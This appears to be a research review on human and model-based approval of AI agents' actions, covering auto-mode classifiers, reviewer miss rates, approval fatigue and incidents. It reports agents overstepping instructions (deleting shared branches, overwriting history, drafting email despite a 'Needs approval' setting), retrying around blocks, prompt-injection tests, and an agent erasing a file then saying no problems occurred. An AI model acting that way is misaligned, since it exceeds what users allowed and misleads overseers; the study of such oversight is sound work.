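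A perfect record can also be weak evidence. Microsoft suggests watching the agent for two to four weeks, which would give only 14 to 28 approvals for a problem that occurs once a day. If none of those actions was harmful, the true rate of harmful actions could be as high as 19% after 14 approvals or 10% after 28 (the upper limits at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 approvals without a harmful action, assuming somebody would have noticed any harm.

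Two weeks may still be enough for a cheap, reversible repair, because mistakes cost so little that the team can grant autonomy early. In the restart example, even if 19% of restarts were harmful, reviewing each one would be worth about $230, far less than the cost of waiting during the outage.

No realistic track record is long enough to justify removing human approval for an irreversible action. If a harmful deletion would cost $10 million and each review costs $20, removing approval makes sense only if fewer than about one deletion in 300,000 is harmful. A team would need roughly 900,000 clean approvals to show this. Jarmak's framework keeps a minimum level of approval however much autonomy an agent earns, and these numbers suggest why some actions should always require approval.

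### How often agents act alone in practice

Published accounts of deployments contain very little information about how often operators use this autonomy. Google reports that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents but not how many of its repairs went ahead without approval. OpsPilot says most teams neither start in Autonomous mode nor stay in Reactive mode, but gives no numbers. AWS and Microsoft document the available settings, but this doesn't show how many customers choose them.

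Organisations that use these products could often calculate the share themselves. Wazuh, for example, records what ran, which mode was in force when the agent requested it, and who approved it, if anyone. Separate figures for each type of action would be more useful, because routine repairs can dominate a total. An agent that restarts servers 400 times without approval and asks before each of 4 irreversible deletions acts alone 99% of the time, even though a person approves every action that can't be undone.

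## Review by a second model or agent

If a team can't have a person approve every action but doesn't want the agent to act unchecked, it can use a second model to approve actions. Products differ in what information they give the second model and in what happens when it rejects an action.

### Classifiers, code reviewers and scoring models

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to check individual actions before they run. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Most Codex commands run inside a sandbox without approval. When a command has to leave the sandbox, a second Codex agent considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effects, then approves or denies it. OpenAI's documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because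 the reviewer handles only requests that would otherwise go to a person. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer works from a condensed transcript of the session, and companies can change the policy it applies.

An AI code reviewer reads the proposed edits in a pull request, often with the surrounding code. Anyone with the right to merge can ignore a reviewer that can only comment, but if its approval counts towards the required number, as GitHub now allows, it shares the authority to release the change. A reviewer with access only to the repository cannot check how much memory the production database server has, so it cannot judge a new connection limit any better than the agent that proposed it.

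A second model scores each output, and a program releases those above a threshold and sends the rest to a person, who makes the final decision. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) study a version in which the first model can revise its answer until it passes. Extra attempts let more answers through, but some may pass because the model eventually makes a mistake that the scorer doesn't detect.

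Cho and Sun therefore had experts grade a sample of answers and used the grades to set the threshold and the number of attempts. On questions about financial reports, the share of tasks released without review rose from 2.50% to 24.17% as the experts graded more answers, and about 1.20% of released answers were wrong. Releasing answers solely because their scores were consistently high either exceeded the 5% error limit or automated at most 1.30% of tasks.

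This would take a lot of expert work for production changes, where the tolerable error rate is much lower. Experts would have to check about 3,000 outputs without finding an error to show that fewer than 0.1% are wrong, by the same calculation as for an agent's track record.

A model's confidence is also an imperfect guide to when it needs help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a model that sorts software tools by what they can do, such as deleting or sending things. When a rule forbade one category, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category. Referring low-confidence cases to the user reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes.

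| Arrangement | What the reviewer receives | What it may decide alone | Who settles a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | The user's messages and the agent's commands | Whether each command runs | The agent tries another way, and the user decides after repeated blocks |
| Codex Auto-review | A condensed transcript and the requested action | Whether an action may leave the sandbox | The agent finds a safer way or asks the user |
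| AI code reviewer that comments | The proposed edits, often with surrounding code | Nothing | Whoever may merge |
| AI code reviewer whose approval counts | The same | One of the required approvals | Whoever may merge, within the repository's rules |
| Scoring model with a threshold | The task and the proposed output | Whether to release high-scoring outputs | The expert who receives the rest |

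### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tools that only read or search run without review, as do edits to files inside the project folder, because the team can inspect those edits through version control. The classifier checks the remaining actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. It doesn't receive tool results either, because a web page or file could contain instructions planted by an attacker.

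The classifier decides whether an action falls into a prohibited category and whether the user authorised it. The default categories include irreversible deletions, weakened security settings, production deployments and changes to shared resources that the agent didn't create. A vague request does not count as authorisation. In a case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode is designed to block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

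When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the session. Most false alarms therefore lead only to a retry, but a retry also gives the agent another chance to take a harmful action that the classifier doesn't recognise. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had refused several of an agent's requests, watched it try another approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

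Companies can still require human approval for particular actions. According to Anthropic's current documentation, rules that forbid a command or require a person's approval for it apply before the classifier does. A team could leave auto mode on and still have an engineer approve every production deployment, as long as its rule matches every form of the deployment command.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

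Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. A fast first check blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overstepping ones. A slower second check re-examines whatever the first one flags. Together, the two checks blocked only 0.4% of the ordinary actions but missed 17% of the overstepping ones.

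Anthropic accepted more missed actions in exchange for far fewer interruptions. That is reasonable for everyday coding, but a team reviewing only production changes might prefer the first check alone, because having a person look at one in twelve safe deployments could be a small burden compared with letting a harmful one through.

The 17% is also uncertain. With 52 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from actions that an employee had refused or that somebody flagged later, so they leave out any that nobody noticed.

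Auto mode did much worse in an independent stress test reported in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, missing 81% of the risky actions across 128 scenarios from software operations. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so this isn't an estimate for ordinary work. Many of the misses were file edits that never reached the classifier. This matters a great deal for production systems because an agent can edit the file that defines a live database without review by auto mode. The protection then has to come when somebody merges or deploys the edit.

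Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic actions that overstepped the user's request and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review. The reviewer denied seven, and three ended with a question to a person. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee.

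A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives a rough idea of how much a reviewer adds. Trajectory Labs planted hostile instructions in material that agents would read. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against an OpenAI model running in Codex without restrictions, and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that no attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against those models without the classifier, so the test gives almost no evidence of how much auto mode contributed.

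### A "Needs approval" setting that did not always ask

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined 21 proposals for letting users control agents and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The products tended either to ask the user constantly or to use an automated reviewer over which the user had little control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission and offered no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings.

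Anthropic's Claude chatbot, a separate product from Claude Code, offered three settings for each action: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, the chatbot created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded that no approval was required. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July.

They conclude that a model was approving some actions behind the setting. The chatbot said it had inferred permission from the request, but a chatbot's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence. The log is good evidence that the product skipped the approval, but not of how that decision was made.

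The user could not insist on being asked and could only cut off the tool entirely. An unwanted email draft does little harm, but an organisation with the same setting on a tool that changes live systems could honestly tell a survey that it requires approval when it doesn't always get it. Codex was more transparent because its automated reviewer had a visible setting. The setting was off by default, but users could not turn it on for some tools and off for others.

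Twelve of the 21 research proposals enforce rules so that the same request always gets the same answer, which isn't guaranteed with a model reviewer. None of the 12 also has both formally defined rules and little work for the user.

### What happens when the reviewer asks a person

Yan compared three kinds of control in an experiment with 113 people with no professional software background. Each supervised an assistant as it handled email, travel and purchases over the same simulated day. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

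One group approved or refused every action. A second group had a model reviewer, which allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant. A third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
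| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for a decision | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

User-written rules blocked the least. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approving every action and 14.5 points less than the model reviewer. The second difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

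The rules caused few of the failures. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the action came up. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had explicitly approved 133. They were also more willing to approve than the other groups, for reasons that can't be determined from the experiment. Almost everyone approved one fairly harmless action, a call to the airport. Without it, the order of the groups is the same, and participants approved 32% of the overreaching actions they were asked about in the first group, 40% in the second and 61% in the third.

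The model reviewer referred all seven overreaching actions to the participant. They went ahead only when participants approved them, which happened 46% of the time. If the model had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions. Referring doubtful cases to a person lets useful work continue, but the protection then depends on that person's judgement.

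The participants were not engineers and had nothing at stake, so the percentages probably don't apply to production changes. An engineer who knows the system might refuse far more often, or might approve quickly to end an outage.

### Why two models can make the same mistake

A reviewing model helps most when its mistakes differ from those of the agent it reviews. Suppose an agent makes ten harmful changes, and the reviewer missed 10% of harmful changes in tests. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, about one of the ten gets through. But if six of them come from a false belief that both models share, the reviewer misses all six and perhaps one of the others.

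Similar models may make the same mistakes because they learned from much the same text, and copies of one model learned from identical text. In the earlier example, a reviewer could confuse seconds with milliseconds just as the agent did. The agent and reviewer can also lack the same facts about the live system, and using a reviewer from another company doesn't solve that.

Anthropic's own test contains a likely example. In most of the missed cases it examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For instance, it could treat a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the shared history. This resembles the agent's original mistake of reading too much into a vague instruction. The classifier and the agent it checks both run on Claude models.

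The design of the reviewer can reduce this overlap. Anthropic's classifier did worse on the overstepping cases when it could read the agent's messages and tool results, perhaps because the agent's framing of the problem influenced it. Trębacz and colleagues add that an agent trained to finish its task is under pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle, while a reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. The same model may therefore judge an action better as a reviewer than as the agent proposing it.

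### A tireless reviewer against a tired one

Automated review can still be useful even if both models make some of the same mistakes, because the alternative is often a person who has stopped paying attention. Backslash Security, a security vendor, argues that the classifier is almost certainly better than a human who approves 93% of requests. However, a high approval rate alone does not show that the person approves requests without reading them.

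Anthropic has since tested this more directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, but auto mode's rate stayed flat.

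Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught six of those. They would have caught about 16 if they had been as likely to catch those as any others, so the commands that auto mode missed were evidently harder for people to spot too. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

This is good evidence that a classifier can outperform an inattentive person, but the testers may have been unusually inattentive because they were working in a test environment, with no code of their own to protect. In Yan's experiment, people who reviewed every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, although they made only 18 decisions and the actions were easier to understand.

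Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions.

Even after these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This is consistent with the findings if the reviewer knows the system well and sees only a few such changes, perhaps three database changes a week, rather than the fifty or more requests a tester might face.

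### How common it is, and what it authorises

Automated checking of agents' actions is already widespread. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, but it remained optional for enterprise customers, who are probably more likely to run large production systems. Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees. At OpenAI, Auto-review mode accounts for most of the Codex desktop app's usage, measured in tokens (the units of text a model processes). In the open-source projects discussed earlier, agents were often the only reviewers of other agents' pull requests.

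There is much less evidence that organisations let a second model authorise production changes. Anthropic says several customers use auto mode as their "production default", but this refers to the everyday setting for coding sessions. The classifier decides which commands an agent may run while preparing a change. At Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, engineers still review the agents' finished pull requests.

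The large surveys don't show how often a second model reviews an agent's change before it takes effect. JumpCloud's figure for automated review covers only review after the action. In Pan and colleagues' study, one team uses software to merge code migrations, but that software may be an ordinary test program rather than a model. GitHub offers an option to count an AI approval, but that doesn't show how many customers use it.

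Some organisations may be giving a model this authority without having decided to. If an engineer's account can change a live database and the engineer turns on auto mode, the classifier may be the only check on the agent's command before it runs, even if the organisation's written policy requires human approval.

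## Why review steps are hard to add and keep

Agents can prepare changes faster than people can read them. If a team wants a person to approve each change but doesn't have enough reviewer time, changes wait or reviewers read less of them. More staff would not solve every problem, because approval requests often omit information reviewers need, and some older systems have no place to add an approval step.

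### More changes than people can review

The best evidence on reviewers' workload comes from one mid-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not limit how much developers used its AI coding tools.

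Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Some of the extra work came from managers, who opened about 86% more pull requests after adopting AI, the largest increase of any group.

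The company coped mainly by using automated review. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also wrote less in their reviews. The share of pull requests with a human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled.

People reviewed more code after the increase, even though the share they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were about 310 afterwards. People commented on about 39 of the original 100 and about 65 of the 310. But the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99.

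He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They describe the merge rate as "essentially flat", although it drifted down from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers did more work after merging AI-written code, but bug fixes did not take up a disproportionate share of it. These are fairly weak tests of quality, because lenient reviewers keep the merge rate high, a large increase in new pull requests lowers the share that are reversals, and none of the measures counts outages.

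Evidence from other organisations is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects and finds that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for all types of pull request. The paper calls this "suggestive of reduced attention", but longer and more repetitive code would also lower the figure. The human review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traceable AI use than for others. This gap disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

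Growth like this can quickly overwhelm an approval gate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose six reviewers each have an hour a day for approvals and need ten minutes per change. They can review 36 changes a day, which is enough to keep up with 30 proposals a day. If proposals grow by the same factor of 2.09, about 63 arrive each day and the backlog grows by 27 a day. After two working weeks, 270 changes are waiting, and a new one waits about seven and a half working days for review.

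| Response | Changes needing a person per day | Changes reviewers can clear per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 63 | 36 | Backlog grows by 27 a day |
| Add five reviewers | 63 | 66 | Fits |
| Spend 5.5 minutes on each change | 63 | 65 | Fits, with about half the time for each review |
| Pre-approve 60% of changes | 25 | 36 | Fits |
| Pre-approve 60%, but the rest take 17 minutes each | 25 | 21 | Backlog grows by 4 a day |

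Pre-approval seems to require the least effort, but it works only if the remaining changes take less than about 14 minutes each to review. They could easily take longer, because teams usually pre-approve the simple changes first. Changes may also get bigger. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. If review time grew in proportion, a ten-minute review would take about 17 minutes. An automated reviewer could review some of the changes instead, but it would have the weaknesses described in the previous section.

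The 2.09 figure includes growth in volume from all causes. He and colleagues' main estimate for the effect of AI alone is about 1.46 times. Reviewers have to deal with the whole increase, whatever caused it. But this company was unusually keen on AI, so most others have probably seen slower growth.

### Waiting for approval

At the same company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Waits were longest for changes that a person reviewed with written comments. Before the increase, nine in ten of these were finished within about 63 hours of the first edit. At the peak, it took about 114 hours for nine in ten to be finished, and in 2026 it still took about 73.

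The company's overall figure improved much more, because fewer changes went through this kind of review. A team that tracks only its overall waiting time could therefore conclude that its reviewers had become faster when they were reviewing a smaller share of the changes. (During an outage, as discussed earlier, even a wait of a few minutes can cost more than the review saves.)

Slow approval may also make changes riskier. In 2019, research by Google's DORA group found that approval from outside the team was associated with slower delivery and no fewer failed changes. DORA attributes this partly to teams releasing larger batches of changes less often when approval is slow, since a larger batch has a bigger effect on the live system. DORA also warns that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals, which makes the batches larger still.

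The 2018 book *Accelerate*, which reports the programme's earlier results, also says that external approval was correlated with slower recovery from failures, and calls it worse than having no approval process at all (quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*). Correlations aren't enough to support the second claim, because organisations with no approval process might differ in many other ways.

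This research covered approval by managers and boards outside the team, not peer review, which DORA recommends. The findings are an argument against sending every agent's change to a central committee, but not against having an engineer on the team approve it. Peer review also has limits, as the company with twice the load per reviewer found.

DORA's 2025 report on AI-assisted software development, as cited by He and colleagues, estimates that 90% of developers had adopted AI. With adoption this widespread, many teams probably face growing review queues, but the estimate does not show which form of approval works best for changes that agents write.

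### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when somebody has to approve many similar requests. Salerno and colleagues give the most detailed account of it among software developers. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and used the answers to write a survey, which 115 other people completed. The questions about permission requests went only to people who had noticed an agent asking for permission, and 107 answered them.

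| What respondents said about permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They look harder at requests to write, delete or gain privileges | 76.6% |
| They look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |
| They are more careful at work than on personal projects | 30.8% |

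Respondents could agree with more than one statement, and the first three shares add up to slightly more than 100%. The answers are also not very precise. Elsewhere in the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, far more than the 47.7% who said they read requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than 33.6% have grown less careful, because respondents were reporting on themselves. They recruited through professional contacts and social media, so the sample may not be typical.

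The interviews suggest that repetition and time pressure are separate reasons why review steps are hard to keep. One participant had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. A third said that if he had three hours to deliver some work, he would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Sending fewer requests would help the first two, but probably not the third.

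The study covers tools developers use for their own work, so applying it to production gates is an inference. Engineers might pay more attention at a production gate, because most respondents said they look harder at the kind of request it would show them. But an engineer who approves thirty similar restarts a week faces the same repetition, and an outage creates more time pressure than most deadlines.

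Some users go further and turn approval requests off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking the user. Many of these rules were very broad, such as permission to run any Python program, which is close to permission to do anything. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

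Anthropic published these figures to support making auto mode the default, but they record what users did, which makes them more reliable than a survey on this point. Judging by these figures, a gate is unlikely to last if the people it slows down can remove it. An organisation can let only administrators change the settings for its production gates, but it will then hear more complaints about the gates.

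### What a 93% approval rate can show

The best-known figure on approval fatigue comes from Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode, which says that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests. Anthropic later reported 97%. Approval rates alone don't show that users approve without reading, although people often interpret them that way. Showing that would also require knowing how many requests deserved approval.

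Reviewers with the same approval rate can differ widely in how many harmful requests they stop. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, seven of them harmful. A careful reviewer refuses those seven and approves 93%. A reviewer who refuses seven at random, without reading any of the requests, also approves 93% but stops an average of only about 0.5 harmful requests.

Telling them apart requires planting harmful requests and counting how many the reviewer refuses, or measuring how long each decision takes. An approval one second after a forty-line script appears is good evidence that the reviewer didn't read it, although a long delay doesn't prove that they did. Anthropic's later test with planted commands, described in the previous section, is therefore much better evidence of inattention than the 93%.

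Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them but only 3% of its permission requests, so they don't approve everything. The difference between the two rates doesn't measure inattention, though, because people can reject a safe plan if they prefer a different design.

Boards that review changes made by people have similar approval rates. *Implementing technology change*, a review by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. Change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. The FCA says this raises questions about how effective the boards are.

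That may be so, but the approval rate is again weak evidence for it. The firms made nearly 68,000 major changes, which led to 2,600 incidents, a rate of 3.8%. A board that rejected only the changes that would cause incidents would still have approved about 96% of all changes. The incidents show that harmful changes got past the firms' controls, but they don't show how many others the boards stopped.

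A review step may also help even if it never rejects a change. Engineers may prepare a change more carefully if they know they will have to explain it. The FCA also suggests that many boards act as "flight control", coordinating changes rather than judging them. At firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year, a smaller share of changes caused incidents. This is only a correlation, and it covers governance as a whole rather than boards in particular.

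### Requests that leave out what matters

A reviewer who reads every request can still approve a harmful one if the request does not show what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to send a file called report.csv to a company's auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. But the user said to send only summary totals, and the agent built the file from raw invoice data several steps earlier.

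A request to restart a production server can similarly look harmless if the reviewer doesn't know that the agent changed a configuration file an hour earlier and that the restart will apply the new settings.

Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting requests, each on a separate group of 20 volunteers. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

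| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

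Volunteers given only a short description approved 73% of all requests, although only half should have been approved. The approval rate shows a problem in this case because the researchers knew the correct decisions.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising that information around the consequence may have helped further, but the difference could be due to chance. After adjustment, harmful approvals were 7.9 points lower, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either layout. The volunteers were unpaid and dealt with office tasks such as email and purchasing, so the exact rates probably don't apply to engineers.

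Better information also takes longer to read. At these speeds, reviewing 100 requests would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 64 minutes with the full log. A team that improves its requests without reducing their number may therefore increase its backlog or its reviewers' fatigue.

The reviewer may also need information that nobody has before the command runs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, describes an agent asking to run a routine command that builds a program. If one of the program's outside components is malicious, the command can also read the user's private key and change their machine's settings, but the text of the request is the same either way.

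After a failure, the agent's own account is often no help. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. In one, the agent erased a file and then immediately told the user that no problems had occurred. People post such reports when something fails, so the reports cannot show how common these failures are.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. The user reviews the actual changes to the files instead of guessing them from a command. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and in the other 3 the changes stayed in the staging area for the user to reject. This is a promising way to let one decision cover many commands, at least for files. A restart or a payment takes effect outside the file system, so a reviewer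 still has to judge it in advance.

### Rules for when to ask

A team can reduce the number of requests by deciding in advance which changes need approval, but such a rule is hard to write. Respondents to Dynatrace's survey named this difficulty more often than any other technical barrier, and Salerno and colleagues' survey helps explain why. Nearly all of its respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 69.2% were less willing to allow deletions. A program can check fairly easily whether an action only reads data or deletes something. But 67.3% were also less willing to approve an action that didn't fit the task, which is harder to check because it depends on what the person had in mind.

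Developers also disagree about how strictly to limit the same action. Most were cautious about deletions, but 23.4% said they would never allow an agent to delete anything. A team needs one rule for everybody, so some members will find it too lax and others will look for ways around it because they find it too strict.

Even a rule that everyone supports can be hard to express in software. In 52 of the 290 reports that Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected, a filter checked the text of a command rather than its effect. The filter built into Codex has 120 rules and about 4,700 lines of code, but its rules still cannot cover every command that deletes a file.

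Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline. If engineers approved 200 configuration changes without reading them, software that learned a rule from those approvals would keep approving similar changes that nobody had read. Asking people to write the rules themselves may not help either, since most of the rules that participants wrote in Yan's experiment told the assistant to ask.

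Some organisations avoid the problem by requiring the same approval for everything. Forrester found that a significant share still sent every change to an advisory board. DORA lists this as a common mistake because it takes reviewers' time away from the changes that need concentration. DORA suggests measuring the percentage of changes that need manual approval at each risk level: low, medium and high. If the three percentages are nearly the same, the team probably has no working rule for when to ask for approval.

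### Reviewers with the right knowledge

The capacity example assumed that a team could add five reviewers, but the team may not have five more people who can judge the changes. He and colleagues counted reviewers but did not measure their skill. Jarmak writes that in large organisations review capacity was scarce before agents began proposing changes. The code in these organisations spans many repositories and several programming languages, and no reviewer inspects the whole system.

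He et al. cite research suggesting that it is still mainly experienced developers who can evaluate and debug AI output, and that AI-assisted programming leaves more of the maintenance to a shrinking group of them. They also cite an argument that people who rely on AI for a long time can lose these skills. If all this is right, the shortage will get worse, because companies will need more experienced reviewers while fewer people gain the experience. The evidence for this is much thinner than the evidence on volume.

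Teams also have trouble identifying who is qualified to review, because people tend to overestimate their own understanding. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of 115 people, 73.0% believed they fully understood how their agents behaved, yet 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed, so at least a third gave both answers. Among the 18 interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, almost half described only partial understanding or none. A manager who asks for volunteers to approve production changes may get the most confident engineers rather than the most knowledgeable.

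### Older systems with no place for a gate

Some older systems have no code repository or intermediate program that can hold a change until somebody approves it. An engineer logs in and changes a setting by hand, and a manager records the approval in a separate ticket. An agent with the same login can make the change even if nobody has approved the ticket. The organisation can withhold the login and have an engineer carry out the agent's recommendations, or build an interface in front of the old system, though that may cost more than the agent saves.

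The closest evidence on how often systems lack a place for an approval gate comes from the FCA's review of changes made by people in 2019, though the review did not count such systems. More than 90% of the financial firms surveyed relied on some legacy technology. Firms with more of it made less use of public cloud services and DevOps (automating how software is built and released), where an approval gate is easiest to add.

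Firms with more legacy technology also made a larger share of their changes as emergencies, and they shortened some of the usual checks for these changes. In some firms, almost 20% of all changes were emergencies. An approval step would therefore tend to be weakest in the firms whose systems are hardest to change safely, even if those firms managed to add one.

A firm may not control every change to the services it depends on, either. Most firms in the review did not effectively track changes by outside suppliers, and suppliers often did not tell customers about their changes. If a supplier lets an agent change the supplier's systems, the customer's approval gates will not stop that change, and the customer may learn of it only when something breaks.

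## Incidents and the approval rules that followed

Review steps take effort and are hard to keep in place, so it seems plausible that many organisations add them only after something goes wrong. Five incidents between July 2025 and July 2026 were reported in enough detail to test this. A company involved made changes after each one, but human approval was only one of several remedies, and no company has confirmed a new approval rule specifically for changes made with AI.

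### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week. One lasted about six hours and stopped customers from checking out. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described a briefing note for a meeting about the site's recent problems. In the note, senior vice president Dave Treadwell listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". According to the newspaper, he added that any AI-assisted change by a junior or mid-level engineer needs sign-off from someone more senior.

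Other publications soon reported this rule as fact. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* called it a new requirement, and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, a business school commentary, said Amazon had introduced the extra senior reviews.

In its published response, Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. That denial alone could still be true if the rule were older, or if it covered all engineers whether or not they use AI. However, *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes, which directly contradicts the newspaper's account.

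The Financial Times saw the internal document, so the sign-off rule was probably more than a rumour. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never put into force. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays the newspaper's report that somebody removed a reference to AI-assisted changes from the document before the meeting. Since Amazon denies the rule and nobody has shown it in operation, the rule is poor evidence that a company adopted approval for AI-assisted changes.

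The evidence for a broader rule is better. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that can directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review each change, record it in an internal approval tool and use an automated system that applies Amazon's reliability rules. The reset applied to changes in general, so the report is consistent with Amazon's denial that it added a rule for AI. Amazon's published response doesn't mention the reset.

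The documents also suggest that weak enforcement of approval rules was a bigger problem than a lack of them. On 5 March, somebody deployed a production change without going through Amazon's formal documentation and approval process, and the resulting outage reportedly led to 6.3 million lost orders. Requiring a second reviewer would not stop engineers from skipping the process unless the deployment system also rejected changes that lacked a recorded approval.

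Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It was probably the outage of 2 March, which NDTV links to Amazon's AI assistant Q and to about 120,000 lost orders. Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems let one engineer's mistake spread too far. That accounts for the size of the outage better than for the mistake itself, which began with the tool's advice.

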